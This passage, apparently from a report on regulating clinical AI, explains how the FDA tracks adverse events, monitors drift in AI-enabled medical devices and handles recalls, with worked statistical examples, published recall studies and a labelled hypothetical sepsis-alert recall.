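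The new system should publish reports almost immediately and make it easier to compare products. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), it gives access to device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's public search covers ten years. In May the FDA also announced that it would retire some of the codes that makers use to describe events. But the duty to report hasn't changed, and a report that arrives eight months late and says only "malfunction" will be no more informative in the new database.

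### Injury reports about a surgical navigation system

A Reuters investigation of the TruDi Navigation System shows how little adverse-event reports can prove. The system shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its distributor, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning feature in 2021.

Reuters found that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before the change. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to which at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One described a punctured skull base, and two described strokes after damage to a major artery.

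Nobody has established that the AI caused any of these injuries. Both stroke patients have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the software change. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both patients. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, and a court order keeps some evidence secret.

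Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), about nine times as many. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be unchanged. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. But a ninefold rise in use is a lot for a product already three years on the market, so the increase justifies an investigation. Investigators would need the number of operations in each period, the software version in each report and the logs of where the system placed the instruments, none of which are in the public record.

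### Looking for patterns

Drug regulators have a partial solution to the missing denominator. They compare the mix of events reported for one drug with the mix for others. The proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = (share of the product's reports that mention the event) / (share of other products' reports that mention it)

Suppose that MAUDE held 200 reports about one brand of sepsis alert, 40 of which said that an alert had failed to appear. Among 5,000 reports about similar software, 250 said the same:

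PRR = (40/200) / (250/5,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Analysts of drug reports often treat a reporting ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases, as a reason to investigate further. They don't need to know how many patients the product was used on to apply this method. The FDA publishes possible drug safety problems in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

The method would currently work poorly for models. It depends on reporters describing events in the same way, and in most reports about AI-enabled devices they describe the event only as "malfunction". Because 98 percent of the reports are about five devices, the comparison group would mainly reflect those five. The ratio also can't reveal a fault that all the products share, such as missed cases that nobody reports. More detailed codes for AI errors would help with the first problem, but solving the others requires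 looking for errors without waiting for reports.

### Active monitoring

Hospitals and manufacturers can look for errors in three main ways, and the FDA suggests versions of all three in its discussion paper on generative devices.

The first method is to repeat the original accuracy tests on a schedule. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank proposal, would reuse the test data from the maker's application to the FDA, which is cheap because experts have already labelled the data. Products with stable results would be tested less and less often. This is a sensible way to check products that adapt in use or that the supplier may change. It is almost useless for finding drift in a locked model, which will always give the same answers for the same scans. The hospital needs recently labelled cases to find out whether today's patients differ from those in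 the test data. The think tank allows for such tests and would also have hospitals that use the same product pool their results, so that a hospital with unusually many errors stands out.

Clinicians can also review a sample of cases, but they have to include patients for whom the model raised no alert to find the cases it missed. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 inpatients a month, 500 of them with sepsis. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 350 of those with sepsis, and misses 150 among the other 9,000. A doctor who reviews 200 random patients without alerts would expect to find about three with sepsis. The 95 percent confidence interval for three in 200 runs from 0.3 to 4.3 percent, so the true number of misses could be from about 30 to 390. Checking whether the model had flagged each patient who left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis is more efficient. That finds most of the 150,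 but the random sample is still useful for finding patients whose doctors also missed the diagnosis.

Automatic drift detection monitors the model's inputs and outputs, without waiting for diagnoses. If a model normally flags 10 percent of 1,000 patients a week, chance alone makes the weekly figure vary with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A hospital could investigate whenever the figure is more than three standard errors from normal, which means below 7.2 or above 12.8 percent. Chance would trigger an investigation about once in 370 weeks. Tracking 20 independent measures would produce a false warning about every 18 weeks, which is tolerable if someone has time to look into it.

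Such a check would catch a broken laboratory feed in the first week. It can also pick up a change in the patients, like the one at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the accuracy of sepsis models fell sharply. But it can't show whether a change matters, because the alert rate may also rise when more patients really are in danger, as in a flu outbreak.

The evidence on how well monitoring works is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 publications and found only 18 that met its criteria, few of which monitored a model in live use. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and radiology was the most common field. The review excluded hospitals' internal reports and regulators' documents, so more monitoring takes place than it counted.

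Several of the 18 studies found that a model's overall accuracy does not reveal every problem. Chi and colleagues saw calibration get worse while the model still ranked patients fairly well, and Kore and colleagues found important changes in the data with no obvious fall in overall performance. Rohren and colleagues found that false positives varied with the make of the scanner, and they recorded a probable case of a doctor trusting the AI too much. Cook and colleagues tracked scans that never reached the model because of routing faults, which a review of the model's outputs alone would have missed.

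Monitoring was most useful where someone had the job of responding to problems. Cook and colleagues changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Thomas and colleagues had consultants read cases a second time and looked for the root causes of misses. But hospitals differed widely in how much they monitored. Price notes that insurers rarely pay for monitoring and that hospitals gain little by sharing their findings, so poorer hospitals may not be able to afford it and richer ones may not bother. No trial seems to have tested whether monitoring improves patient outcomes, and El Arab and colleagues say such interventional evidence is largely absent. Hospitals should still monitor, because undetected faults can do harm, but nobody knows how much monitoring is worth its cost.

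A hospital can make its monitoring more useful by deciding in advance how to respond to each finding. It might review a single missed case, warn staff and the manufacturer after three similar misses in a month, and return to standard care immediately if the model loses all its input data.

### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

Monitoring is also difficult because a correct alert looks like a false alarm in the records if it leads to treatment that prevents the illness. Drug safety monitoring largely avoids this problem.

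Suppose that a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is:

300 / 1,000 = 30 percent

Staff now act on the alerts, and treatment saves 100 of the 300. The hospital's records show only the other 200:

(300 − 100) / 1,000 = 20 percent

Measured precision has fallen by a third, although the model and the patients are the same. Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 150 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model identifies 300 of 450 patients, or 67 percent, but the recorded figure is 200 of 350, or 57 percent.

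A second hospital would have the same records if its model had actually got worse and treatment did nothing. In that case, only 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and all 200 still did with it. Measured precision is 20 percent at both hospitals, even though the first should keep its model and the second should repair or replace it.

The wrong response can do serious harm. Suppose that all 100 saved patients came from a group of 200 with high lactate, a sign of severe illness. Without treatment, 120 of the 200 (60 percent) would have deteriorated, but with it only 20 (10 percent) did. If the maker retrains the model on these records, the new version will put the risk for such patients at only 10 percent. With an alert threshold of 20 percent, it will stop alerting staff to them, and up to 100 of the next 200 may deteriorate even though an alert could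 have saved them. In one study from the review, Kim and colleagues (2025; not the legal analyst cited earlier) showed that such feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that monitoring that accounts for this feedback can avoid harmful retraining.

### Keeping a group without alerts

The most direct remedy is to hide the alerts for a small random group of flagged patients, who then get standard care. Suppose a hospital does this for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients. About 30 of them will deteriorate, so the model's true precision is about 30 percent and the hospital learns that the model is still accurate. Of the 900 patients with alerts, 180, or 20 percent, will deteriorate, and this lower rate shows that the alerts still help.

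The alerts prevent deterioration in one flagged patient in ten, so hiding 100 of them means that about ten patients deteriorate who otherwise would not have. A sample of 100 also gives an imprecise estimate of the deterioration rate without alerts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 39 percent. To narrow it to 3 points on either side, the hospital would need to hide alerts for about 900 patients, and about 90 of them would deteriorate as a result.

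Permanently withholding a model's alerts for one group of patients raises the same ethical issues as hiding them in a trial, so it is very hard to defend once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives. Similarly, regulators don't ask drug makers to keep a few patients on placebo indefinitely to check that an antibiotic still works.

After a major update to a model, the earlier trial may no longer apply, and it becomes uncertain again whether the alerts help patients. A hospital could then hide alerts from staff for a few months, with approval from an ethics committee and a rule for stopping early. It could hide them only for patients just above the alert threshold, who have the least to lose. The result would not apply to patients with the highest scores, but staff would probably have noticed many of those patients without an alert. The hospital should tell patients about the arrangement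 and let them opt out, since its purpose is partly research and some of them could be worse off.

If withholding alerts is unacceptable, the hospital can randomly assign patients to the old or new version of the model, so that everyone is still monitored. If patients do worse with the new version, the hospital has a reason to return to the old one. This comparison can't show how many patients would deteriorate without any alert, and it will show no difference if both versions have drifted equally.

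Another option is to estimate precision from flagged patients whom staff didn't treat, giving extra weight to those who resemble the treated ones. This exposes nobody to additional risk, but staff usually have a reason for not treating someone. If the untreated patients looked well to an experienced nurse for reasons the records don't show, they will do better than the treated patients would have done without treatment. The estimate will then be too low, which is the error the hospital was trying to correct.

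Counting treatment as a sign that the alert was right has the opposite fault, because a patient who got antibiotics because of a false alarm would count as a success. A model could get a perfect score if its alerts led doctors to treat everyone. It is better to have clinicians judge whether the patient needed urgent attention, using only the information available at the time and without seeing the model's score. Their judgments don't depend on whether the treatment worked, but they are slow to collect and no more reliable than clinicians' ability to predict who will deteriorate, which the hospital bought the model to help with.

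## Recalling a model or switching it off

Most drug recalls involve a batch with a manufacturing fault, so pharmacies return that batch and keep selling the drug from other batches. Occasionally, as with Vioxx, the drug itself is the problem and the maker stops selling it. A fault in a model version also affects every copy, but the maker can often repair or replace the version within hours, so hospitals don't have to give up the product.

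### Recall law for devices

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. Removal means taking the device away from where people use it. Correction means dealing with it there, for example by repairing, adjusting, relabelling, destroying or inspecting it, or by monitoring the patients who depend on it.

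The FDA puts each recall in one of three classes. The numbering runs the opposite way from the device classes, so Class I is the most serious:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause harm.

Makers start almost all recalls themselves, though the FDA can ask for one in urgent situations. If a maker won't act and the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The maker can ask for a hearing, and the FDA may later expand the order into a recall.

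A maker that begins a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health must report it within 10 working days, according to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. The report must list any injuries, the number of devices and the name of every customer, and include copies of what the maker told those customers. The duty applies even if a user's mistake caused the problem, and the maker does not admit fault by reporting. For a Class III problem, the maker only has to keep a record.

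The 10 days start when the maker begins the correction, not when it discovers the fault. A maker that spends six months deciding what to do has not broken this rule, although it may have missed the deadlines for reporting adverse events.

The maker must then notify its customers and, in most recalls, check that they have acted. Depending on the danger, this check may cover all customers, as few as 2 percent of them, or none. The FDA's advice on these notices dates from a time when products were physical, and it suggests telegrams, mailgrams or first-class letters, preferably marked in bold red type. A software maker can also show the warning on screen in place of the score.

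### Patches, rollbacks and shutdowns

A maker that finds a fault in a sepsis alert has four main options:

| Action | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Correct the code that misreads a blood test | The new version may have new faults |
| Rollback | Go back to the previous version | The previous version's own faults return |
| Narrower intended use | Stop offering the alert for children | Staff may ignore the new label unless the software enforces it |
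| Shutdown | Turn the alert off at every hospital | Patients lose whatever benefit it gave |

All four can legally be corrections. Even deleting a program fits the definition of a correction better than that of a removal, because a correction can include destruction, while a removal involves moving a device somewhere else. Since a "correction" can be anything from a new label to a complete shutdown, hospitals should look at the recall's class and instructions rather than rely on that word.

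Many fixes never enter the recall statistics. A maker does not have to report a change that improves a device's performance or quality without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation (eCFR). Suppose an update raises a sepsis alert's sensitivity from 75 to 80 percent. The update is an improvement if the label had always listed 75 percent. But if the label listed 80 percent and a bug had lowered the figure, the update corrects a fault, and the maker may have to report it. A hospital that reads only "version 3.2: improved accuracy" cannot tell whether the update corrected a fault.

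Other fixes appear in the statistics years late. Recall Atlas' *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026) reproduces FDA data on a September 2026 recall of a heart-pump controller for problems the maker had fixed in 2019. The controller is not known to be an AI product, but if a clinical model's recall were recorded similarly late, every study done in the meantime would miss it.

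### Two studies of recalled AI-enabled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 devices in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent). The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, for a total of 182. Of these, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

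That 43 percent is partly due to timing, because devices cleared in 2023 had not yet had time for a late recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices with no recall, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. It was 96.6 percent after one year, 93.5 percent after three and 91.8 percent after five. First recalls were therefore still most common in the first year, at about 3.4 percent of devices, compared with about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and less than 1 percent a year after that.

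Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if makers recalled 4 percent of validated devices, they would have recalled about 10 percent of the others.

The second study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43 (4.8 percent). Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a hazard ratio for recall of 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers still listed missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1, a lenient standard for a model with more than 30 candidate factors.

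The raw figures look much more like the first study's:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Combining the last two rows and comparing them with the first gives an odds ratio of (30/368) / (13/492), or 3.1. The two sets of data broadly agree, so most of the gap must come from the analysis.

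Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls and used a method that pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect. They also accounted for whether a product included hardware, which the first study did not. Makers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of stand-alone software. If products with hardware less often come with a clinical study, hardware could explain part of the first study's result. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after the devices went on sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides some of the effect they were looking for.

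Neither study can show that trials prevent recalls. Few of the devices had a randomized trial, and Lee and colleagues counted tests on stored data as validation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which used the same sample of 903 devices, found details of the study design for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study. Companies that publish studies may also engineer their devices more carefully, or may have fewer customers. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the first study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls", a stronger claim than the data support.

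A recall is also an imperfect sign of a bad product. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in the first study but had 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But big companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to report them. A small company's faulty model may stay in use because nobody has checked it for faults.

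### Whether the model was at fault

Recall records rarely show whether a machine-learning model caused the problem. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls of 510(k) devices by root cause. "Software design" accounted for 42 percent, and changes to software, labels, suppliers or processes accounted for 7 percent. In another 23 percent, the maker was still investigating. A software design fault could be a badly trained model or a program that attaches a scan to the wrong patient. The paper criticizes the FDA's databases for containing too little information about things like drift and how users interact with a model.

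In the study by Lee and colleagues, 109 of the 182 events involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a model could have caused. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which more likely came from the surrounding hardware or chemicals.

Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how people used a device were the most common trigger for recalls. Their data don't establish this, because they coded every kind of problem ever reported about a device, whether or not it was related to the recall. They also found more recalls among devices with a field safety notice, the letter that makers in Europe send to customers about a corrective action. This is to be expected, since one fault can lead to both a notice and a recall.

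Individual recall records are more informative. The two products below both analyse patient data automatically. The FDA's records don't show whether they use machine learning, but a clinical model could fail in the same ways.

Philips sells a service that monitors patients' hearts at home through a wearable patch. Its software picks out possible rhythm problems for a technician to check, and the technician alerts the patient's doctor if necessary. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software ran with one analysis step disabled, so some events never reached a technician. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, these events included episodes of dangerously fast heartbeat that the algorithm had correctly detected. The FDA classified this as a Class I recall and knew of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem.

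Philips sent its correction letters on 18 December 2024, five months after the end of the affected period. The main work was reviewing old recordings. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* noted that nobody had to return hardware or update software. Doctors could log in to a website, choose patients from a list and have Philips reprocess their data. Philips did not contact patients itself, so a patient whose doctor ignored the letter might never learn of a missed arrhythmia.

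The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) gives the cause as "use error" and lists 41,282 customers but only one copy of the software. Counting recalled units works well for pacemakers, but it gives almost no indication of the size of this recall.

The other product, Neuroreader, measures the volume of brain structures on MRI scans. Its Danish maker had distributed version 2.4 with a reference database different from the one the FDA had cleared. With the wrong database, the software could measure a brain correctly but mislead users about whether the volume was normal. Because the software ran in the cloud, the maker could replace it at once for all 43 sites, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Neuroreader Medical Image Processing Software* (2021). The replacement, version 2.5, restored the cleared database. The FDA closed the recall eight months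 later. The record does not list any rechecking of scans that version 2.4 had already processed.

### An invented recall after a laboratory changes its units

Suppose that 40 hospitals use a sepsis alert. It expects lactate in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and for a patient whose other measurements are typical it calculates risk as follows:

ln(risk / (1 − risk)) = −5 + 0.1 × lactate

The model gives a very ill patient with a lactate of 36 mg/dL a risk of 20 percent, above the alert threshold of 10 percent. One Monday, a laboratory that serves three of the hospitals switches to reporting lactate in millimoles per litre. The same blood sample now reads 4, and the model puts the patient's risk at 1 percent, so no alert appears. If the laboratory had changed its units in the other direction, almost every patient would have triggered an alert and staff would have noticed within the hour.

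A weekly check of the model's inputs finds that the typical lactate value has dropped from 14 to 1.5. No plausible change in patients could cause this, so the hospital acts without waiting for proof that anyone has been harmed.

The senior doctor on duty turns the alert off. The hospital gave that doctor the authority in advance because the maker's support line might take a day to answer. The maker then checks lactate values at the other 39 hospitals, finds the same drop at two of them and turns the alert off there, while the remaining 37 keep it running.

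*Notice.* The maker calls the three hospitals and puts this message on the alert screen:

> URGENT: MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION. Version 3.2 of the sepsis alert has misread lactate results at your hospital since 06:00 last Monday. Very ill patients may have had low scores. The alert is now off. Go back to four-hourly sepsis checks on every ward. Examine the patients on the attached list within one hour, starting at the top. Press "confirm" when a doctor has the list. We will phone any ward that has not confirmed within 15 minutes.

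The other 37 hospitals get a different message, which tells them to contact the maker before their laboratory changes any units.

When the alert is switched off, the three hospitals return to standard care. Nurses who have relied on it for two years may be out of practice at spotting sepsis, so each ward keeps a printed checklist and each hospital brings in extra staff for the first night. The screen has to display "alert off" because a tired nurse could take a blank space to mean that the patient is safe.

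Rolling back to version 3.1 makes the alert safe because that version checks the unit of each result and rejects results with unexpected units. The developers dropped this check in version 3.2. After the rollback, the alert will give no score for patients with a lactate result until someone adds a unit conversion. Without the check in version 3.1, rolling back would not have helped, because the change was in the laboratory and not in the model.

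*Review of past patients.* The three hospitals scored 750 patients during the week. The maker corrects the units, reruns all the scores and finds that 75 patients should have triggered an alert but only 30 did. Of the 45 who were missed, 14 are still in hospital, 25 have gone home and six have died. The maker should list these patients before it investigates the cause, so that doctors can see the 14 immediately. Nurses phone the 25 the same day. Independent reviewers examine the six deaths, and the hospitals tell all 45 patients or their families what happened.

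If each alert cuts the risk of death by 2 percentage points, as in the earlier invented trial, the 45 missing alerts caused about 0.9 deaths (45 × 0.02). The reviewers probably won't be able to tell which of the six deaths, if any, an alert would have prevented.

*Return.* The hospitals agree to turn the alert back on when four conditions hold:

- The repaired version produces the 75 expected alerts when the maker reruns the week's records.
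- It rejects test results that the maker has deliberately entered in the wrong units.
- The laboratory has promised 30 days' notice of any change.
- The alert has run silently for two days with a normal number of alerts.

Extending the silent run as a precaution would lead to about 1.5 more deaths for each added week, based on the trial's figures, because the three hospitals would go without the 75 alerts they normally have in a week.

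The maker must report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, even though the laboratory contributed to the fault. The FDA would probably classify the recall as Class I, because untreated sepsis can kill.

### Harm from sudden withdrawal

The FDA tells companies to consider the "continued availability of essential products" when they plan a recall. Doctors already know that stopping a treatment can cause harm. For example, patients who abruptly stop taking beta blockers can develop heart trouble.

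In the hypothetical case, a nervous maker might have turned the alert off at all 40 hospitals. The 37 unaffected hospitals would then have lost 925 alerts a week, and about 18 more patients would have died each week. Shutting down everywhere makes sense if nobody knows the cause and the fault could be anywhere, but it does more harm than good once the maker can identify the affected sites.

The case for turning the alert off is less clear, even at the three affected hospitals. The faulty version still raised 30 correct alerts a week, which would save 0.6 lives a week if each was as useful as usual. But nurses may take the silence about the other 45 patients as reassurance. If false reassurance raised the death rate among those 45 by more than 1.3 percentage points (0.6/45), patients would be better off without the alert. Nobody would know the actual increase on the day. Turning the alert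 off is still the better choice, because nurses can make up for missing alerts only if they know not to rely on the system.

A model is harder to withdraw once a hospital has reorganized its work around it. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the 44 percent reduction in reading workload in the MASAI trial would need 79 percent more reading capacity (1/0.56) on the day the software stopped. It would have to postpone screening or read each mammogram once instead of twice. Clinics in this position should arrange in advance to borrow radiologists or send their scans elsewhere.

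Losing the use of a device can be dangerous enough to prompt a recall. In October 2026, the FDA classified a recall of a Philips portable ultrasound system as Class I because the software could lose a probe's registration and block scanning until the user went online, which may be impossible outside a hospital (Recall Atlas' *Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System recall (Oct 2026)* (2026)). A remote off switch for a clinical model poses the same risk if it can be triggered by mistake.

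### Tracing versions and embedded models

A maker that recalls a drug needs to know which pharmacies received which batch. Devices are traced instead by a unique device identifier, a code whose fixed part gives the version or model. This is often too coarse for software. The Philips fault lay in a setting and persisted through versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the affected patients could be identified by date but not by version number alone. Likewise, according to an FDA record, a fault in Intelerad's image viewer made one PET scan measurement wrong only for scans taken on days when the clocks changed. A hospital can find those patients in minutes if it has logged when each version and setting was in use and which patients the software scored.

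Models inside other products are harder to find. *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026) records that Siemens is removing three brain-imaging applications from certain CT scanners because they lacked FDA clearance. The notice names the applications, one of which is named after a standard stroke score. Hospitals can keep the scanners because the applications were separate programs. If a model is part of the software that produces the image, hospitals can't turn it off without losing the scanner too.

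Tracing is hardest when many products share one language model. The FDA has asked for views on letting a model's developer file technical information with the agency for device makers to cite. Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). If the shared model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, each maker would have to decide separately whether to recall its product, so a hospital might turn off one chatbot while another with the same fault kept running. A public list of the model each device uses would let regulators and hospitals act on all affected devices together.

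Recall law does not cover exempt decision-support software, so hospitals that use it need their own off switch.

### Clearances that expire

Recalls require somebody to find a fault. Lee and colleagues propose instead that clearances lapse unless the maker produces confirmatory data. Dai suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device had no public clinical data, no validation after sale and no proof that it works in practice. Dai said the alternative is to require human studies before sale (Optometry Times, 2025).

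Drug law has a precedent in accelerated approval, under which the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, provided the company runs a confirmatory trial. The agency can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not conduct it with due diligence.

The recall studies are a weak argument for a five-year limit on clearances. In Lee and colleagues' data, about four-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were first recalled within three, so most of those faults would be discovered before any clearance expired. The stronger argument is that a useless model may never be recalled. An alert that works exactly as labeled but saves nobody can stay on sale indefinitely, and an expiry date would force its maker to find out whether it benefits patients.

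The effect of requiring confirmation would depend on what evidence the FDA accepted. If it demanded a registered prospective trial, authorization for nearly all current products could lapse, since Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to one. Hospitals could then lose hundreds of useful products at once. If the FDA accepted any clinical performance study, the requirement would change little, since more than half of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues followed would already qualify, including 13 of the 43 that makers later recalled.

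A workable rule would have the FDA decide, when it clears a product, what evidence the maker must later report and by when. The maker of a sepsis alert might have three years to report a randomized trial that measures deaths, while the maker of a measurement aid might only have to repeat its accuracy tests on recent patients. A maker that missed the deadline would first have to stop selling to new hospitals, which would give existing customers time to find a replacement. The rule would also have to specify which version the evidence must cover, or a maker could renew its clearance with a trial of software it no longer sells.

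Congress would probably have to authorize such a scheme. The proposed reform of EU device law would do the opposite by ending fixed five-year recertification.
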